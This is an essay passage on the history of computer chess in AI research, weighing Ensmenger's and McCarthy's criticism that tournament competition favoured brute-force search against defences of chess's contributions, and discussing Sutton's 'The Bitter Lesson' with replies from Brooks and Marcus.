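In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended his use of expensive computer time for chess by calling the game the Drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Ensmenger (2011) extended the comparison. Fruit flies suited the study of heredity, and their popularity led geneticists to neglect embryology. Ensmenger argued that chess had a similar effect on artificial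 intelligence by drawing researchers towards minimax and deep search.

Part of his explanation is that minimax was convenient. It was easy to program, and Microchess, written in 1976, fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. Programmers could experiment with the evaluation without breaking the search, and they needed little knowledge of chess. Their programs also became stronger with every faster computer.

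Chess also had established ratings, tournaments and notation, so programs could compete and researchers could show steady progress in public. This was valuable in the 1970s, when a critical British report on artificial intelligence contributed to funding cuts. Matches between American and Soviet programs attracted attention, and from 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for a program that could beat the world champion. In Ensmenger's view, the focus on winning pushed aside other approaches and yielded "little in terms of fundamental theoretical insights".

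Ensmenger explains well why so many people worked on chess, but he tends to treat minimax and brute force as the same thing. The early selective programs and Samuel's learning program also used minimax. He writes that minimax had replaced all other approaches by the end of the 1960s, but selective programs won the North American championships until 1972. Slate and Atkin then gave up selection because they were unhappy with how it worked, so the change had a technical reason as well as a social one. The prize money probably mattered little. L. Stephen Coles reported in *Computer Chess*, a 1994 article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, that developing Deep Blue was likely to cost IBM about $1 million, ten times what it could win.

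John McCarthy had made a similar complaint from inside the field in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (1989), where he blamed two motives, sport and commerce. The tournament schedule encouraged programmers to plan only one to three years ahead, and both motives gave them reasons to keep their improvements obscure or secret. He also blamed research funders. A manager at DARPA, the US defense research agency, had agreed that a student's work on chess patterns was worthwhile, but asked him not to acknowledge the agency's support.

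McCarthy repeated the criticism in *Science* a month after Deep Blue's victory. He wrote in *AI as Sport* (1997) that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He listed three human abilities that chess programs had given up or never acquired:

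- People select a few promising moves to examine.
- They recognize that a move is bad because it resembles one they have already rejected, while programs reject the same moves millions of times.
- They divide a position into parts and study each part separately. McCarthy thought people would play almost as well on a board four times as wide, while existing programs would be unable to search deeply.

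He wanted tournaments with strict limits on computing, such as one second per move on identical machines. In 1989 he had suggested contests to solve a chess problem while examining the fewest positions.

In 1989 McCarthy predicted that programs could become thousands or even millions of times more efficient at searching. Stockfish 8 supports the lower figure. Coles wrote that most of the best programs in 1994 examined 5,000 to 10,000 positions a second. If Stockfish 8 ran no faster than that on a 486, it could match Kasparov with less than a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's average speed. But Stockfish's developers achieved this by testing their changes in large numbers of games, so a strong focus on winning did not prevent the gains McCarthy wanted. He was wrong to consider dividing up the board "absolutely necessary" in Go, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a separate procedure for doing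 so.

The best evidence that competition held back research on learning is Schaeffer's statement for the 1991 panel, written while he was leading the Chinook team. He wrote that the link between speed and playing strength encouraged short projects, such as making a move generator 10% faster, at the expense of long ones, such as chess programs that learn. Levinson, the panel's chairman, was working on such a program, Morph, which learned patterns from its own games and looked only one ply ahead. He thought brute force had been so successful that researchers had tried little else.

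In chess, a faster or better search was usually the way to win the next tournament, so competition probably increased an advantage that search already had. In some other games, competition encouraged learning instead. In shogi, for example, Bonanza's championship win helped persuade rival programmers to adopt its kind of learning.

Several members of the panel defended chess's contribution to AI. In a statement titled "Chess Was Good for AI Research", David Wilkins credited chess with ideas that had spread to other areas, including exhaustive databases, alpha-beta pruning and iterative deepening. He thought this was a good return on very little funding. Schaeffer agreed that iterative deepening was useful for other search problems, but he wasn't sure that the results had justified the effort. Tony Marsland argued that twenty years of championships had shown clearly which methods worked, and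 that fields such as theorem proving and machine translation should test their programs against each other in the same way.

Ensmenger judged chess by the theories it produced and Wilkins by the methods, so both could be right. Ensmenger also concluded that computer chess had "no such second act" as fruit-fly research had, but this has not held up. Six years later, DeepMind used chess to test whether AlphaZero's learning method would work beyond Go.

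### "The Bitter Lesson"

*Learning to Play* recalls a common view that the old chess programs had beaten human intellect by brute force. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew a broader conclusion from seventy years of research. He argued that computing becomes exponentially cheaper, but researchers usually work as if the amount available will stay the same. They therefore build in their own knowledge of the problem, which helps at first but later reaches a plateau and can even hold back progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from general methods that improve as computing power grows.

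Sutton named two such methods, search and learning. He wrote that the chess program that beat Kasparov relied on massive, deep search, and that researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game "were not good losers". Go followed the same course twenty years later, but with learning from self-play as well. He also gave examples from speech recognition and computer vision, where statistical methods and then neural networks replaced hand-designed rules.

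Sutton groups search and learning together throughout this history and contrasts both with hand-written knowledge. In one important respect, this fits the history of these programs better than the usual account, in which search prevailed over learning in the 1970s and learning prevailed over search in the 2010s. *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (2025) points out that the search algorithms in the strongest chess programs have remained largely unchanged while neural networks took over the evaluation, as happened in Stockfish.

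Samuel's program used both of the methods Sutton recommends, search and learning. On this view, its weakness was the part a human supplied, the fixed list of terms that Samuel himself blamed for the program's plateau.

The roboticist Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that learning systems still need human ingenuity, which now goes into designing the structure of each network and deciding how to train it. Networks for labeling images, for instance, have a built-in assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the picture, and learning this from examples would take vastly more computing. People do similar work on game programs, such as designing the threat inputs for Stockfish 18.

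Brooks also wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity and the human work of preparing data. He warned that only very large companies could pay for some kinds of training, and that chips were improving more slowly than before. AlphaZero's 5,000 TPUs illustrate his point about cost, although volunteers later supplied the computing power to train Leela. His point about data applies less to board games, because a program that knows the rules can generate as many games as its computing time allows.

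The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to the claim that AlphaZero had started from a blank slate. According to *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), he described it as a hybrid that benefited from prior human knowledge as well as learning. People gave it the rules of each game and the tree search, neither of which it could have learned. His objection answers the stronger claims about AlphaZero well, but it is less effective against Sutton, who wanted people to build in general methods such as search and leave out what they had discovered about a particular problem.

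Deep Blue fits Sutton's argument less well. Its search was massive, as he says, but its designers also considered its elaborate, largely hand-set evaluation critical. Chinook, too, combined a great deal of computing with expert knowledge. These programs support the view that computing power was necessary, but they also relied on human knowledge.

Sutton's essay also does not settle how much of the progress came from faster computers. *Measuring hardware overhang* attributes to Sutton the view that clever algorithms are worth a factor of two or less, while more computing is worth orders of magnitude, but his essay gives no such figures. It is about which kinds of methods make the best use of more computing, so the finding that better software greatly improved Stockfish does not refute it.

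Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is least helpful on timing. It says that the extra computing arrives "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project", but in chess, learned evaluations did not beat the best hand-set ones until nearly sixty years after Samuel's paper. Programmers who had committed to learning from self-play in 1973, when Slate and Atkin switched to full-width search, would have spent most of their careers writing weaker programs than their rivals.
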